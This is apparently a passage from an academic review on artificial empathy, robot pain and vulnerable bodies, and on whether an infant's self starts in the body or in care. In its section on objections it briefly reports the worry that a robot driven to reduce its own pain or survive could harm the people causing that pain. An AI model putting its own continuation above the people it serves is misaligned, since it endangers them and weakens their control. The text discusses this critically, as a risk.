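Other researchers want shared affect in machines for safety. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Damasio and Man, argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise emotions or to display suitable responses. A human sociopath can do both and still harm people. They conclude that a safe machine must be "artificially vulnerable" as well as fully empathic. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (Crable), a University of Southern California news article,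 Damasio says that such a machine must plan and behave as though harm to others were happening to itself.

Yoshida and Man's simulations fit the argument's point about recognition, since an agent that knew exactly how hungry its partner was let the partner starve. The comparison supports a role for coupling but not for vulnerability, because every agent they tested had needs of its own. In the worked case, the fed agent's own need is its only reason not to pass the food, which is why the weight on its partner's drive has to exceed 0.1. An agent that never got hungry, and whose drive consisted entirely of its partner's, would pass food at any positive weight.

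Having needs did help somewhat in the decoding experiments, where the agent learned what hunger looks like from its own changing energy. But a robot could learn in the same way from any internal variable it shared with its partner, even if running low on it could not kill the robot. Man and Damasio's separate argument for building machines with vulnerable bodies is about whether anything can matter to a machine at all.

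*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, again including Damasio, 2025) offers an explanation of how concern for others might arise without a designer adding it. It starts from an agent that can be damaged and can die. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, the agent should keep as many options open as possible. The paper measures this as "empowerment", the agent's capacity to influence what happens next. Other agents can increase or reduce those options, so protecting a reliable partner may be a good long-term strategy. The paper also suggests that an agent with imperfect control over its own body has no sharp boundary around itself. Its model of itself may come to include a partner that coordinates closely with it, and it may then look after that partner too.

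The paper outlines a framework for testing these ideas but reports no experiment. The strategic part of the argument gives an agent no reason to feed Yoshida and Man's trapped partner, which can never do anything in return. Such care would then have to come from the expanding self, but a passive partner that never coordinates with anyone seems unlikely to trigger that expansion. A theory of care has to cover this case, because a newborn baby can also do little for its parents. Experimenters could train vulnerable agents with no coupling term, first alongside partners that can rescue them and then alongside partners that cannot, and see whether the agents still help. They could also add an agent that cannot be damaged but whose drive depends on its partner's, to test whether vulnerability has any effect beyond that of coupling.

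## Does empathy in a robot require pain or a body that can fail?

Yoshida and Man's simulated agents fed a hungry partner only when the partner's need counted towards their own drive, a link the designers wrote into the program. In two proposals from 2019, empathy would instead develop from the robot's own condition. Asada proposed starting with pain, and Kingson Man and Damasio with a body that can fail.

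### Asada's five steps

Asada (2019), in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics*, sets out a working hypothesis in five steps:

1. Engineers build a pain system into a robot so that it can feel pain.
2. The robot develops a mirror neuron system, through which it may feel pain in others.
3. Emotional contagion, affective empathy, cognitive empathy and sympathy develop.
4. A "proto-morality" emerges.
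5. The robot becomes a moral agent, and people owe it moral consideration in return.

The third step condenses the seven-step sequence of self and emotion that Asada had proposed earlier.

Pain has two components in the human brain. The sensory component registers the pain's location, intensity and type. The affective component makes it unpleasant and moves the person to do something about it. Asada cites a 2004 brain-imaging study by Singer and colleagues, in which only the affective component played a part in people's empathy when they observed loved ones in painful situations. To share someone's pain, a robot therefore needs the affective component above all.

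Asada's plan is roughly that a robot whose hand is hit by a hammer would store what the situation looked like and learn what brings relief, such as pulling away or rubbing the spot. (Rubbing helps people because ordinary touch signals partly block pain signals in the spinal cord.) If the robot later saw a child hit her thumb, the sight would remind it of its own accident and set off the affective component again. The robot would then do for the child what had relieved its own pain.

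Very little of this existed in 2019. Asada's group had built a soft touch sensor, a silicone cylinder containing a rubber disc full of iron particles, with four flat coils to detect the disc's position. Pressing the cylinder shifts the disc and changes the coils' electrical properties, from which the sensor estimates the force in three directions. When the researchers rubbed it with a finger and then struck it with a hammer, the blow produced a much sharper signal. For the later steps, Asada cited robot models his group had already published.

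| Step | Experimental support in 2019 | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Pain system | A sensor that tells a soft touch from a hard one | That the robot would feel anything |
| Pain in others | A robot that linked its own arm movements to someone else's | That mirroring would extend to pain |
| Empathy | Models that matched facial expressions or shared pleasure | That sharing pain would lead to sympathy |
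| Proto-morality | None | All of it |
| Moral agent | None | All of it |

Asada was open about this, calling the moral part "a story of fantasy". He also listed three unsolved technical problems: connecting the sensory component of pain to the affective one, recalling the robot's own experience when it sees someone else's pain, and choosing an action that would help. The first problem belongs to step one, where the sensor supplies information for the sensory component, which Singer's participants did not share. Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that Asada gives no empirical evidence for either of his first two steps. This is slightly harsh on the second step, since the mirroring model did run on a robot, although it mirrored arm-waving rather than pain.

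### Affetto and Damasio's reply

In February 2020, Asada told a scientific meeting in Seattle that his group had connected touch sensors in soft artificial skin to a robot that could signal emotions. Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain* describes the robot, Affetto, as an unsettlingly realistic child's head that can turn touch and pain signals into facial expressions. It winces when pressure passes a threshold. Asada suggested that such work might lead to robots that recognise pain in people, which would help in caring for the elderly.

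Damasio told Science News that a robot of this kind was like one that smiles when someone talks to it, "a device for communication of the machine to a human". He thought it was an interesting development, but different from a robot designed to compute some sort of internal experience.

His criticism fits Affetto as built. If engineers disconnected its sensors, Affetto would stop wincing but otherwise work as well as before. People who cannot feel pain are much worse off. Sharkey (2024), in *Could a robot feel pain?*, describes people with congenital analgesia, a rare genetic condition, who injure themselves repeatedly and make the injuries worse by not resting the damaged part. Asada did plan for the pain signal to feed into memory and learning as well as the face, but the demonstration did not include memory or learning.

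Engineers have since built more capable skins. In December 2025, City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) announced one with "active pain detection". According to TechSpot, pressure above a set threshold made a robotic arm recoil without waiting for a central controller, and a connected robotic face changed its expression with the force. Each sensor also sends a regular pulse, so the system can tell when a patch of skin has been damaged or disconnected. That comes a little closer to what Damasio wanted, because the robot registers the state of its own skin as well as what is pressing on it.

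Some of these engineers avoid claiming that their robots feel pain. The University of Glasgow's *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots*, which describes another skin, calls "pain" shorthand for learning from a stimulus. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann, 2026) prefers "artificial nociception", which means detecting and encoding potentially damaging stimulation, with no claim about subjective pain. The team covered an industrial arm with ten pressure pads and converted the change in a pad's pressure, $p$, measured in hectopascals (hPa), into a "pain gain", $G$, between 0 and 1. Below 6 hPa, $G$ is 0 and the arm carries on with its task. At 9 hPa it is 0.175, at 16 hPa it is 0.675, and from 20 hPa upwards it is 1, which triggers a full withdrawal. The team chose these thresholds by trial and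 error for their own arm, so $G$ measures how hard someone is pressing, whether or not the arm is in danger.

They also asked 15 people to compare three withdrawal reflexes. One copied the human pattern, in which the joints that move depend on where and how hard the arm is touched. Another moved the same joints by the same amount wherever the person touched the arm. People picked this cruder reflex as the most natural and human-like. With so few participants the ranking could change, but it is a good reason not to judge a robot's inner workings by how convincing its reactions look.

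### Man and Damasio's alternative

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) ask whose goals ordinary intelligent machines pursue. An organism has its own goal of staying alive, which it pursues through homeostasis. In their account, feelings are the mental expression of how well homeostasis is working. They propose building machines that have to keep themselves in working order, so that what happens to a machine affects whether it can keep functioning.

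Man and Damasio would therefore start by "introducing vulnerability", in a phrase quoted by ScienceAlert, whereas designers usually make a robot tougher by adding armour or processing power. They look to soft robotics because a soft, touch-sensitive body allows richer contact with the world than a rigid metal one and can also register threats to itself.

They expect such a machine to have "equivalents to feeling", but do not promise that it would feel as people do. In a passage quoted by Nerdist, they suggest that robots might benefit from acting as if they had feelings even if they never achieved full inner experience. Their 2019 paper is a proposal, and they did not build a robot for it.

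*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) later tested vulnerability in software, using a neural network that identifies handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the network's learning rate (how much it changes after each example), and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could "ingest" or reject the current digit. It simulated both choices and picked the one that let it classify recent images more accurately.

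The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that images of a 0 might be labeled 9. A network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate when the labels never changed, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed once every 100 images. The vulnerable network kept improving even with changes that frequent.

It is doubtful that vulnerability produced this advantage. In the published pseudocode, a digit has whatever effect the network predicts from its own classification. If the network mistakes a 9 for a 4, its learning rate falls as it would for a 4, a change it has already tested in simulation, so the effect always matches the prediction even when the classification is wrong. Man and colleagues compared the network only with others whose learning rates stayed constant or drifted at random. They would also need to compare it with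 one that tests higher and lower learning rates in the same way but doesn't have to ingest anything. If that network did equally well, the benefit would come from adjusting the learning rate. They acknowledge that they tested only two simple sets of images and did not compare their method with standard ways of adapting the learning rate.

### What the two proposals share

In both proposals, a robot has bad states of its own before it comes to care about anyone else's. In both, empathy is also meant as a safeguard. Asada hopes it could fulfil Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Man and Damasio want it to restrain machines that look after themselves.

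Asada disagrees with Man and Damasio about what makes a state bad. In Asada's robot, a signal counts as pain because a designer connected it to a pain system. In Man and Damasio's, a state is bad because the machine works less well in it or is closer to breaking down. For example, a soft robotic arm driven by air pressure might develop a slow leak, which a sensor for hard blows would not register. A robot that regulated its own condition would detect the falling pressure and have a reason to act, and it would also register the improvement after a repair. In Asada's starting point, the only obvious counterpart to that improvement is the end of pain.

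Asada says more than Man and Damasio about how one agent's state could come to affect another's. Man and Damasio propose, as Man and colleagues restate it, giving machines more feelings so that they can comprehend the self-interest of others. But in Yoshida and Man's later simulations, agents did not help when they comprehended another's state but their own state was not coupled to it. A robot could combine the two proposals. A vulnerable body would give it states that matter to it, and mirroring would couple those states to other agents' states.

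Damasio now seems to require more than a body that can break. Interviewed for Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he said that a sufficiently vulnerable robot could develop consciousness, although of a different kind from ours. He agreed that a robot is vulnerable in that anyone can unplug it or take an axe to it. But a living body is born, grows, declines and dies, whereas a robot's on/off switch always works the same way. He said engineers could program decay into a robot, but that nobody knows enough about robots. It therefore remains unclear how closely a robot's existence would have to resemble a life.

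### Two objections to building it

Lim and Yalçin approach the question through authenticity. They compare the robot to a theme park castle, which can have all the right towers but would be more convincing if artisans had built it by the old methods. They tentatively suggest that a robot that says it is sorry may likewise need to have experienced distress, because people can always ask how it could understand something it has never felt. They also note that robots can build on each other's learning, so one robot's bad experiences might serve many others.

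They then give two reasons to hesitate. Creating a robot that can feel pain might amount to inflicting pain on it, and the benefits might not justify that. The robot would also be driven to reduce its own pain, with something like a survival instinct. It might try to get rid of whatever was causing the pain, which could include the people who had come to it for empathy.

Others take the first objection further. Joanna Bryson, whom Sharkey cites, sees no reason to make a robot suffer, even to help it detect damage, and thinks owners should know that their robots are replaceable and do not suffer. A 2021 paper by Thomas Metzinger, cited in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), argues for a global moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology", meaning artificially created conscious experience.

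The first objection applies only if the robot really feels pain, but the second applies either way, since a program can act to reduce a pain variable without feeling anything. Designers who say their robot's pain is only a variable therefore answer the first objection but not the second. They also give up the authenticity that was Lim and Yalçin's reason for considering pain.

Man and colleagues acknowledge that self-preserving robots could be dangerous and again propose empathy as the solution. But their robot would have a stake in its own survival from the start, while its empathy would have to develop and then outweigh that stake when the two conflicted. They do not explain what would ensure this. If a robot only has to notice pain and help, weak self-preservation would be safer, and Yoshida and Man's simulations suggest that it need not prevent helping.

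### Do pain signals add up to pain?

Sharkey argues that robots such as Affetto do not feel pain. Nociception is a reflex response to something harmful and may involve no awareness, while pain is always an experience. Either can occur without the other, since people feel pain in limbs they have lost and soldiers sometimes fail to notice their wounds. Sharkey counts Affetto and similar robots as progress on reflexes only.

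Sharkey would hold robots to the standards that biologists apply to animals. In experiments by Victoria Braithwaite and Lynne Sneddon, trout injected with bee venom or vinegar behaved as though in distress until they were given morphine. Biologists also check whether an animal's nervous system processes the harmful signal centrally, whether the animal guards its wounds, and whether it learns to give itself painkillers. Robots meet few of these criteria. Sharkey's more basic objection is that a living body continually produces and maintains itself, while a robot depends on parts made elsewhere. She concludes that there is no good reason to try to build robots that feel pain.

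The philosopher John Danaher replies that a robot deserves moral status if it behaves roughly like an animal that has it, whatever is going on inside. This standard is too easy to meet. As Jilles Smids points out, when a robot dog whimpers after a kick, the most likely explanation is that someone designed it to whimper.

A better reply accepts the distinction between nociception and pain. The distinction shows that detecting damage is not enough for feeling, but it does not rule out a machine that feels. National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) similarly notes that thermostats detect cold without suffering from it. Man and Damasio can agree, since Damasio's complaint about Affetto was much the same as Sharkey's. To rule out their machine as well, Sharkey needs the stronger claim that only a living, self-producing body can feel. Every creature known to feel has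 such a body, but it also has a nervous system and regulates its internal states, so we cannot tell from these examples which of these features is essential.

Jeff Sebo suggests handling that uncertainty by multiplying the probability that a being is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Affetto would get almost no moral value under this rule, while a machine built to Man and Damasio's plan might get more. But Sharkey warns that believing a robot has feelings could lead people to waste care on it or trust it to look after a child.

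Experimenters could adapt one of the animal tests for a robot with Asada's full pain system, including the mechanism by which rubbing reduces pain. They would offer rubbing in exchange for battery charge and see whether the robot learned to give up more charge after a harder blow, without being programmed to. Affetto could not pass, because its signal affects only its face. But a simple learning program with a penalty for hard blows probably could, so a pass would show that the signal guided the robot's choices, but not whether the robot felt pain. The same behaviour is stronger evidence of pain in a trout, because its nervous system has much more in common with a human's.

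## Does the human self begin in the body alone or in being cared for?

Man and Damasio want to give a robot a body that it has to keep in working order. A newborn has such a body but cannot feed itself, move out of the cold or get away from something that hurts. Theorists disagree about what this helplessness means for the self, and the answer affects how much a robot raised by a caregiver could show. If the self begins in the infant's own body, such a robot could show at most how care changes a self that is already there. If care is part of the self, a robot without a caregiver would lack something basic, however good its sensors were.

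### A self before other people

Damasio starts from the single organism and treats other people only as objects that change its state. The philosopher Dan Zahavi also puts the self before social life, but he starts from experience. In *Self and other*, Zahavi (2015) argues that every conscious experience is like something *for* the one who has it. He calls this "for-me-ness" and regards it as the minimal self. It is not an extra sensation, and having it does not require thinking about oneself. In one of his examples, which Kyselo (2016) discusses at length in *The minimal self needs a social update*, identical twins called Mick and Mack are looking at the same white wall. An observer could find no difference between their experiences, but the difference is obvious to Mick because he is having only one of them.

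Zahavi's and Damasio's positions are further apart than they look, as a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna shows. He imagined a man created fully grown and floating in a void, unable to sense anything, even his own limbs. Avicenna thought the man would still be aware that he existed. Gallagher (2023), in *Minimal self-consciousness and the flying man argument*, points out that nobody has come close to creating these conditions. Sensory deprivation experiments shut out the external world, but people in them seem to feel their heartbeat and breathing more strongly. On Zahavi's view, the floating man would have a minimal self if he were conscious at all, whereas on Damasio's, a man with no signals from his body would have no protoself to build on.

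Zahavi accepts that people also have a richer self, made of commitments and life stories, which depends on others, and that the minimal self and social life appear together in infancy. He denies only that for-me-ness depends on social interaction to be what it is. His main opponent is the psychologist Wolfgang Prinz, who considers the self a social construction. Prinz concluded that people whom nobody had ever treated as selves would be "unconscious zombies", and gave the example of Kaspar Hauser, a nineteenth-century German youth said to have grown up in isolation. Zahavi finds this absurd, and it is hard to disagree, because a neglected baby presumably still has experiences, such as feeling cold.

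### The argument from helplessness

Fotopoulou and Tsakiris (2017) argue in *Mentalizing homeostasis* that other people shape even the minimal self, though they don't go as far as Prinz. By "mentalizing" they mean building a model of the body's signals, whereas psychologists usually mean working out what someone is thinking. They rely on active inference, the theory behind Cittern and colleagues' simulated infants. When a prediction about the body turns out wrong, the brain can revise the prediction or act to make it come true. For example, someone who feels colder than expected can walk until they warm up.

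Their argument has roughly seven steps:

1. The minimal self consists of the feelings of being a living body, such as hunger, warmth and pain.
2. These feelings take shape as the brain builds a predictive model of the body's signals.
3. Building the model takes action as well as perception. The organism has to do something about its hunger and find out what happens.
4. A young infant cannot take the necessary actions. It can suck, shiver, cry and kick, but none of these puts food in its stomach.
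5. Someone else therefore has to act. The infant cries, a caregiver feeds it, and its blood sugar returns to the expected range.
6. The infant therefore builds its model of hunger from what caregivers do, including how soon they come and how they hold it.
7. So the core of the self is "interpersonally constituted".

The third step is too strong. An infant could learn without acting that hunger fades after milk arrives, just as people learn that thunder follows lightning. Acting does help to separate causes from coincidences, but the infant has one very effective action, crying.

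The fourth step is true of hunger and warmth but not of the whole inner body, since a newborn breathes and adjusts its heart rate on its own. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris acknowledge such reflexes but also describe early homeostasis as "wholly dependent" on other bodies. An infant could begin to form a minimal model of itself from the processes it regulates unaided.

Fotopoulou and Tsakiris have a separate argument about touch. A slow caress activates both ordinary touch nerves, which carry information about the hand, and the nerve fibres for pleasant touch, which affect the infant's inner state. Both signals start at the same place and time, so the infant should learn to treat them as one event. They speculate that this helps the infant experience its skin as the boundary between itself and the world. They think caregivers both blur and sharpen this boundary. When parents giggle as they tickle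 a baby, the sound and the feeling may merge into one experience of the baby's own body. When a parent responds late or in the wrong way, the mismatch helps the baby tell itself apart from the parent.

### What the infant experiments show

Some of the evidence concerns contingency detection, the ability to notice that one event depends on another. In 1995, Philippe Rochat and Rachel Morgan showed three- to five-month-old infants video of their own moving legs. The infants responded differently when the image was out of time with their movements or did not match them in space. In 2013, Maria Laura Filippetti and colleagues found that newborns preferred to look at a face being touched in time with touches on their own face. An experimenter provided the matching touches in that study, and Fotopoulou and Tsakiris propose that caregivers do the same in everyday life.

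Infants may not need much care to start telling themselves apart from the world, though. According to Georgie and colleagues, some of the newborns who responded more to another person's touch than to their own were only 24 hours old. A day-old baby has had very little care to learn from, although it has spent months touching itself in the womb. Other bodily knowledge takes much longer to develop. In another study they describe, researchers attached a small buzzer to different parts of infants' bodies between the ages of 3 and 21 months. At 3 to 4 months, the infants responded by moving their whole bodies, and between 4 and 12 months they increasingly reached for the buzzer. A caregiver might speed this up, but the study did not compare different kinds of care.

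Other experiments show that a caregiver's body can calm an infant directly. Gianluca Esposito and colleagues (2013) compared infants under six months whose mothers carried them while walking with infants whose mothers held them while sitting. The carried infants immediately stopped crying and moving about, and their heart rates fell quickly. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris reason that a mother understands her baby equally well sitting or walking, so the difference must come from what her body does. In a 2014 study by Merle Fairhurst and colleagues, stroking slowed nine-month-olds' heart rates only at a speed that suits the pleasant-touch fibres, which respond to roughly 1 to 10 centimetres per second.

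Neither of these experiments measured the infants' sense of self. In 2017, Fotopoulou and Tsakiris knew of no systematic study of whether pleasant touch helps form the minimal self in development. Their closest evidence came from three studies of adults, which found that slow stroking strengthened the rubber hand illusion more than fast stroking did. Della Longa and colleagues' later experiment with five-month-olds found no effect of stroking by hand, which fits poorly with a theory about caregivers.

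Fotopoulou and Tsakiris replied to several published commentaries on their article. In one of these, *Social regulation of allostasis*, Atzil and Barrett (2017) broadly support the article but doubt that the brain has a special system for social touch. They think infants learn that a caregiver's touch usually comes with food, warmth or relief, so the brain processes it along with other signals about the body's needs. If they are right, touch from a machine that reliably fed and warmed a baby might come to have much the same effect as a caregiver's touch.

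Atzil and Barrett think the caregiver's mind matters as well as her body. They point to mothers with postnatal depression, who often look after their babies physically but are less attuned to them, and whose children develop differently on average. This evidence doesn't separate mind from body very well, because a depressed mother may also hold, stroke and talk to her baby differently. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris could accept this evidence anyway, because they expect a mentally absent caregiver to affect a child's personality but think the child would still develop some kind of minimal self.

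### Is care a cause of the self or part of it?

The argument depends most on its last step, from how the infant's model develops to what the self consists of. A mother's milk helps build her baby's bones, but she is not part of the skeleton. Similarly, even if an infant's self could not have developed without a caregiver, care is literally part of that self only if it is impossible to say what the self *is* without mentioning a caregiver.

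Fotopoulou and Tsakiris concede that an infant without caregivers would not be in a "zombie-like" state, and note that the real danger is death. On their view, evolution provides the capacity for feeling, while a child's own development determines what its feelings are like. Care would then help determine what hunger is like for a baby, but not whether there is anyone there to feel it.

Zahavi can accept most of that. In 2017 he replied to a related chapter, *The touched self* (Ciaunica and Fotopoulou, 2017), which draws on research into pleasant touch and interoception to argue that theorists should rethink the minimal self. As Gallagher summarises the reply, Zahavi allowed that social life might transform a person's minimal self, but he objected to reading that transformation back into the infant's first experiences, because people deprived of social contact would then have no consciousness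 at all. This is a good objection to Prinz, but it doesn't apply to Fotopoulou and Tsakiris, who also reject that conclusion. *Embodied mentalization and selfhood*, Zahavi's commentary with Rochat (2017), discusses whether Fotopoulou and Tsakiris's article pays enough attention to development and to how self-awareness and relations with others influence each other.

"Constituted" can also be read in a way that falls between these positions. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris suggest that an infant's model of its own body initially includes the caregiver's, because sensations from both bodies arrive together. The caregiver would then be part of what the infant takes itself to be. This would not make the caregiver part of the infant's self, just as experiencing a rubber hand as one's own does not make it part of one's body. The finding that day-old babies distinguished their own touch from someone else's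 also suggests that the merging is incomplete.

*The 'We' in 'Me'* (Higgins, 2018) builds on work by the philosopher Joel Krueger to argue that infants and caregivers literally share experiences. Newborns have little control over their attention, so a mother directs it for them, for instance by jiggling the baby to make it resume feeding. Adults regulate their emotions partly by choosing what to attend to, which newborns cannot do. Higgins concludes that the caregiver helps constitute *how* the infant experiences things, which goes beyond the two affecting each other.

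But controlling someone's experience is different from sharing it. A driver who brakes hard largely determines what the passenger feels, but the fright is still the passenger's. A mother soothing a screaming baby usually feels something quite different from the baby, and she would be worse at soothing it if she felt the same.

Higgins's conclusion is milder than this argument suggests. He holds that for-me-ness and relations with others arise together in human development, and says explicitly that neither depends on the other. Zahavi also accepts that they arise together, so he and Higgins mainly disagree about whether for-me-ness should count as more primitive.

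Kyselo raises a different objection, that Zahavi's twins are too grown-up. Mick knows that his experience is his and not Mack's, but an infant may have to learn that contrast by dealing with other people. Kyselo also suspects that the example works partly because readers picture two separate bodies, which would bring Zahavi closer to Damasio. Bower, in *Sociality and the minimal self*, argues that Zahavi reaches his asocial minimal self partly by defining "social" too narrowly. Kyselo's point about contrast is good, but a baby can be in pain without comparing its pain with anyone else's, and would learn from others only later that the pain is "mine and not yours".

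The case for care as a cause is therefore strong, and care plausibly affects the quality of an infant's earliest feelings. But nobody in this exchange has shown that care is part of what makes the infant a subject.

### Before birth and after

Anna Ciaunica and colleagues argued in 2021 that interaction with another person starts in the womb. If so, there may be no time when a developing human has experiences but no contact with anyone else. This would answer those who think social influences come too late to shape the minimal self.

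A fetus seems to learn about its body early. Georgie and colleagues cite studies in which fetuses, from as early as 19 weeks, opened their mouths before their hands arrived. There is some evidence that a fetus can tell itself from everything else, but Gallagher treats telling itself from another *person* as a separate and open question. Friston (2017) raises the same problem in another of the commentaries, *Self-evidencing babies*. To a fetus, the wall of the womb might simply be something that isn't itself, rather than another person.

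A simulation supports this more modest interpretation. Yamada and colleagues built a model fetus with a brain, a spinal circuit, muscles and senses, and it formed better maps of its body inside a simulated womb than outside one. Georgie and colleagues attribute this result to regular patterns of movement and sensation that guided the learning. The womb helped as a physical environment, and this explanation does not require a mother who responds to the fetus.

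The argument from helplessness also applies poorly to pregnancy. A fetus depends on its mother even more completely than a newborn does, but the placenta supplies it continuously. It does not get hungry, cry and then have somebody come, the sequence that is supposed to teach a newborn about its own needs.

György Gergely and John Watson give caregivers an important role later on. They hold that infants learn to recognise their own emotions through "marked" mirroring, in which a parent copies the baby's expression but exaggerates it or otherwise signals that it isn't real. A mother might answer a sad face with an exaggerated pout and a soft voice. The marking keeps the baby from concluding that she is sad. The baby also notices that her display depends on its own behaviour, so it connects the display with what it is feeling. Gergely and Watson compare this to biofeedback, where people learn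 to sense internal states such as muscle tension by watching them on a screen.

Fotopoulou and Tsakiris think theories of this kind depend too much on the mother's ability to read her baby's mind, and they look for an earlier, more bodily basis for the self. Marked mirroring also requires the baby to already have a feeling that the mother can mirror, so it cannot explain how feeling begins, though it may explain how children come to know what they feel.

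### A simulated infant with a caregiver

A new simulator provides some of what researchers need to test these ideas. Earlier infant simulators mostly simulated the infant alone, but Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026), in *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, added an adult to MIMo, an existing simulation of an infant's body. MIMo has eyes, a sense of balance, a sense of body position and about three thousand touch sensors, packed most densely on the hands and feet.

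Vaculinova and Hoffmann recorded an actor in a motion-capture suit holding and caressing a newborn-sized doll. In eight recordings of up to 40 seconds, she swayed with the doll, held it on her shoulder or stroked its back. They used these recordings to move the simulated caregiver. The simulator records every contact on the infant's body and whether it came from the infant itself, the caregiver or the surroundings. It also shows what the infant would see.

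To check the simulated contacts, they painted the actor's upper body, had her hold the doll in three poses, and compared the paint marks with the simulation. Most areas matched, but the simulation missed contact with the head, which it represents as a plain sphere. They also replayed the recordings with a two-month-old's body in place of the newborn's. Because the infant was bigger, the caregiver touched the legs less in several holds and the torso relatively more. The same care can therefore produce different sensations as an infant grows.

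The simulated infant touched itself with its hands about as often as real infants do in video studies, but in different places. Real infants explore their bodies, whereas this one is limp and touches itself only when the caregiver's movements press its limbs against it. It also has not learned to tell its own touch from hers, because the simulation software detects which bodies are in contact and labels each touch. Researchers could hide these labels from a learning program, have it infer the origin of each touch, and then check its answers against the labels.

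The main limitation for the dispute about the self is that the infant has no internal needs for the caregiver to regulate. It does not get hungry, cold or upset, so being held makes no difference to its condition. The caregiver does not respond to the infant either, since she only repeats recorded movements. Cittern and colleagues' simulated infant does have internal stress that depends on the caregiver, but it has no body for her to hold.

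Combining the two would let researchers test the argument from helplessness. The infant's energy level would fall over time, and it would cry when the level got low. In one version, a caregiver would pick it up and feed it. In another, a dispenser would provide the same food at the same moments without touching it. In a third, the infant could reach the food by itself. Each infant would learn to predict its own energy level. If infants with a dispenser learned to predict it as well as those with a caregiver, a caregiver's touch would not be necessary for a good model of hunger. If infants with a caregiver came to expect relief as soon as she picked them up, before any food arrived, care would have shaped how they represented hunger, as Fotopoulou and Tsakiris propose.

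The experimenters could then remove the caregiver and let those infants feed themselves. If an infant still tracked its hunger accurately after adjusting to the new routine, the caregiver would have helped build the model without being a continuing part of it. If the model never recovered, even with plenty of food and time to relearn, that would be some evidence of a deeper dependence. Neither result would be evidence about for-me-ness, because the experimenters would be measuring how well a program predicts its energy level, and a program could do that without experiencing anything.

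## Do these robots build a self in Damasio's stages?

Damasio's layers of self are specific enough to check a machine against. *Will we ever have Conscious Machines?* (2020) argues that a programmer could, at least in theory, implement his model of core consciousness completely. None of the robots described so far is an attempt at this, but several have parts that seem to belong to one of his layers.

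### What each layer requires

Under Damasio's 1999 definition, which does not include primordial feelings, a machine with a protoself would need a continuously updated map of the states that keep it running, such as its charge, the temperature of its motors and the load on its joints. The map must also affect what the machine does. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, distinguishes interoceptive variables, which directly influence control, from "passive telemetry", which does not. A robot that slows down as its motor heats up has the beginnings of interoception, while one that only logs the temperature for an engineer to read later has telemetry.

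A core self requires a record that an object has changed the body map. Suppose a lamp heats one robot to 50°C, and hard work heats its twin to the same temperature. If the first robot has registered what the lamp did to it, it should treat the lamp differently afterwards, and its twin should not. A simple learned association between lamps and heat would produce the same behaviour, so researchers would also have to look for an internal state that represents the lamp and the rise in temperature together during the heating.

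To have an autobiographical self, the robot would have to store such episodes, and remembering or expecting one would have to change its present state. For example, when the first robot sees the lamp again, switched off, its arousal should rise even though its temperature has not. A running average is not enough, because it doesn't preserve individual episodes for the robot to recall.

### Four systems compared

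Three of the systems in this table ran on a robot or in simulation. Asada's is a plan that researchers have only partly implemented.

| System | Is its main variable about its own body? | Does it represent its own change? | Does it store episodes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiolle and colleagues' comfort-seeking Nao | No. Arousal depends on how hard the camera images are to learn | No. Comfort lowers arousal, but the robot keeps no record of the cause | No. It keeps what its networks have learned and, in one version, an estimate of people's responsiveness |
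| Lim and Okuno's MEI | Yes. Battery and temperature | No. It learns which voices go with which state | No. It keeps a statistical model of voices |
| Asada's model | Unclear. Pleasure and arousal, with no stated link to the body's condition | Not specified, though it should learn to tell its own emotional state from another's | No |
| Yoshida and Man's agents | Yes, in simulation. Energy | Partly. The reward measures the change but not its cause | No. A recurrent network carries information forward |

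The Nao is the hardest to classify in the first column. Candia-Rivera defines an interoceptive signal by its function rather than its physical origin, and lists prediction-error statistics as a possible example. The Nao's arousal rises with its networks' errors, so it describes something inside the robot. But an interoceptive signal must also encode the system's condition relative to the limits within which it can keep operating. The Nao's arousal has no such limit, since the robot could stay at maximum arousal indefinitely without damage.

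MEI's variable describes its body only coarsely. Its designers reduced battery and temperature to two states, flourishing and distress, so distress could mean a hot motor or a flat battery. Yoshida and Man's agents also have one bodily variable, but their survival depends on it. Yoshida and Man define a vulnerable body as one whose poor condition makes it harder to look after. By that definition, only the agents in the two-dimensional field are clearly vulnerable, because very low energy leaves them unable to move. In the other two settings, a starving agent can act as well as a fed one until the simulation ends.

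None of the systems records what changed it. The Nao calms down when a person touches it, but it doesn't record that the touch calmed it. The adaptive version's estimate of people's responsiveness comes closer, but it isn't tied to a particular person or occasion. MEI links something outside itself, a voice, to a state of its body, but it learns only that the two occurred together, not whether the voice made the state better or worse.

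Lim and Yalçin mention an older robot, Leonardo, that attached good or bad values to objects. Breazeal's group used baby talk to teach it that Cookie Monster was "bad" and Big Bird "good". The method drew on Damasio's idea of somatic markers, bodily reactions that tag things as good or bad for the organism. But Leonardo's values came from its teacher, not from the objects' effects on its body.

Yoshida and Man's agents come closest to having part of a core self. Their reward is the fall in drive, which is the kind of change a core self must register. During training, each agent also learns to predict future reward from what it senses, which in effect links food to an expected improvement in its own condition. But the agent does not receive this reward as an input. The reward only adjusts the network during training, and a trained agent that eats receives only a new energy reading. The network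 might still learn to connect the food with the rise in energy, but Yoshida and Man did not test for this.

It could do so because it carries information from one step to the next in a layer of 16 to 64 units, depending on the setting. The agent continually updates this layer and has no other memory of individual events, so it keeps no separate record of being rescued by its partner.

### A robot that learns from its past

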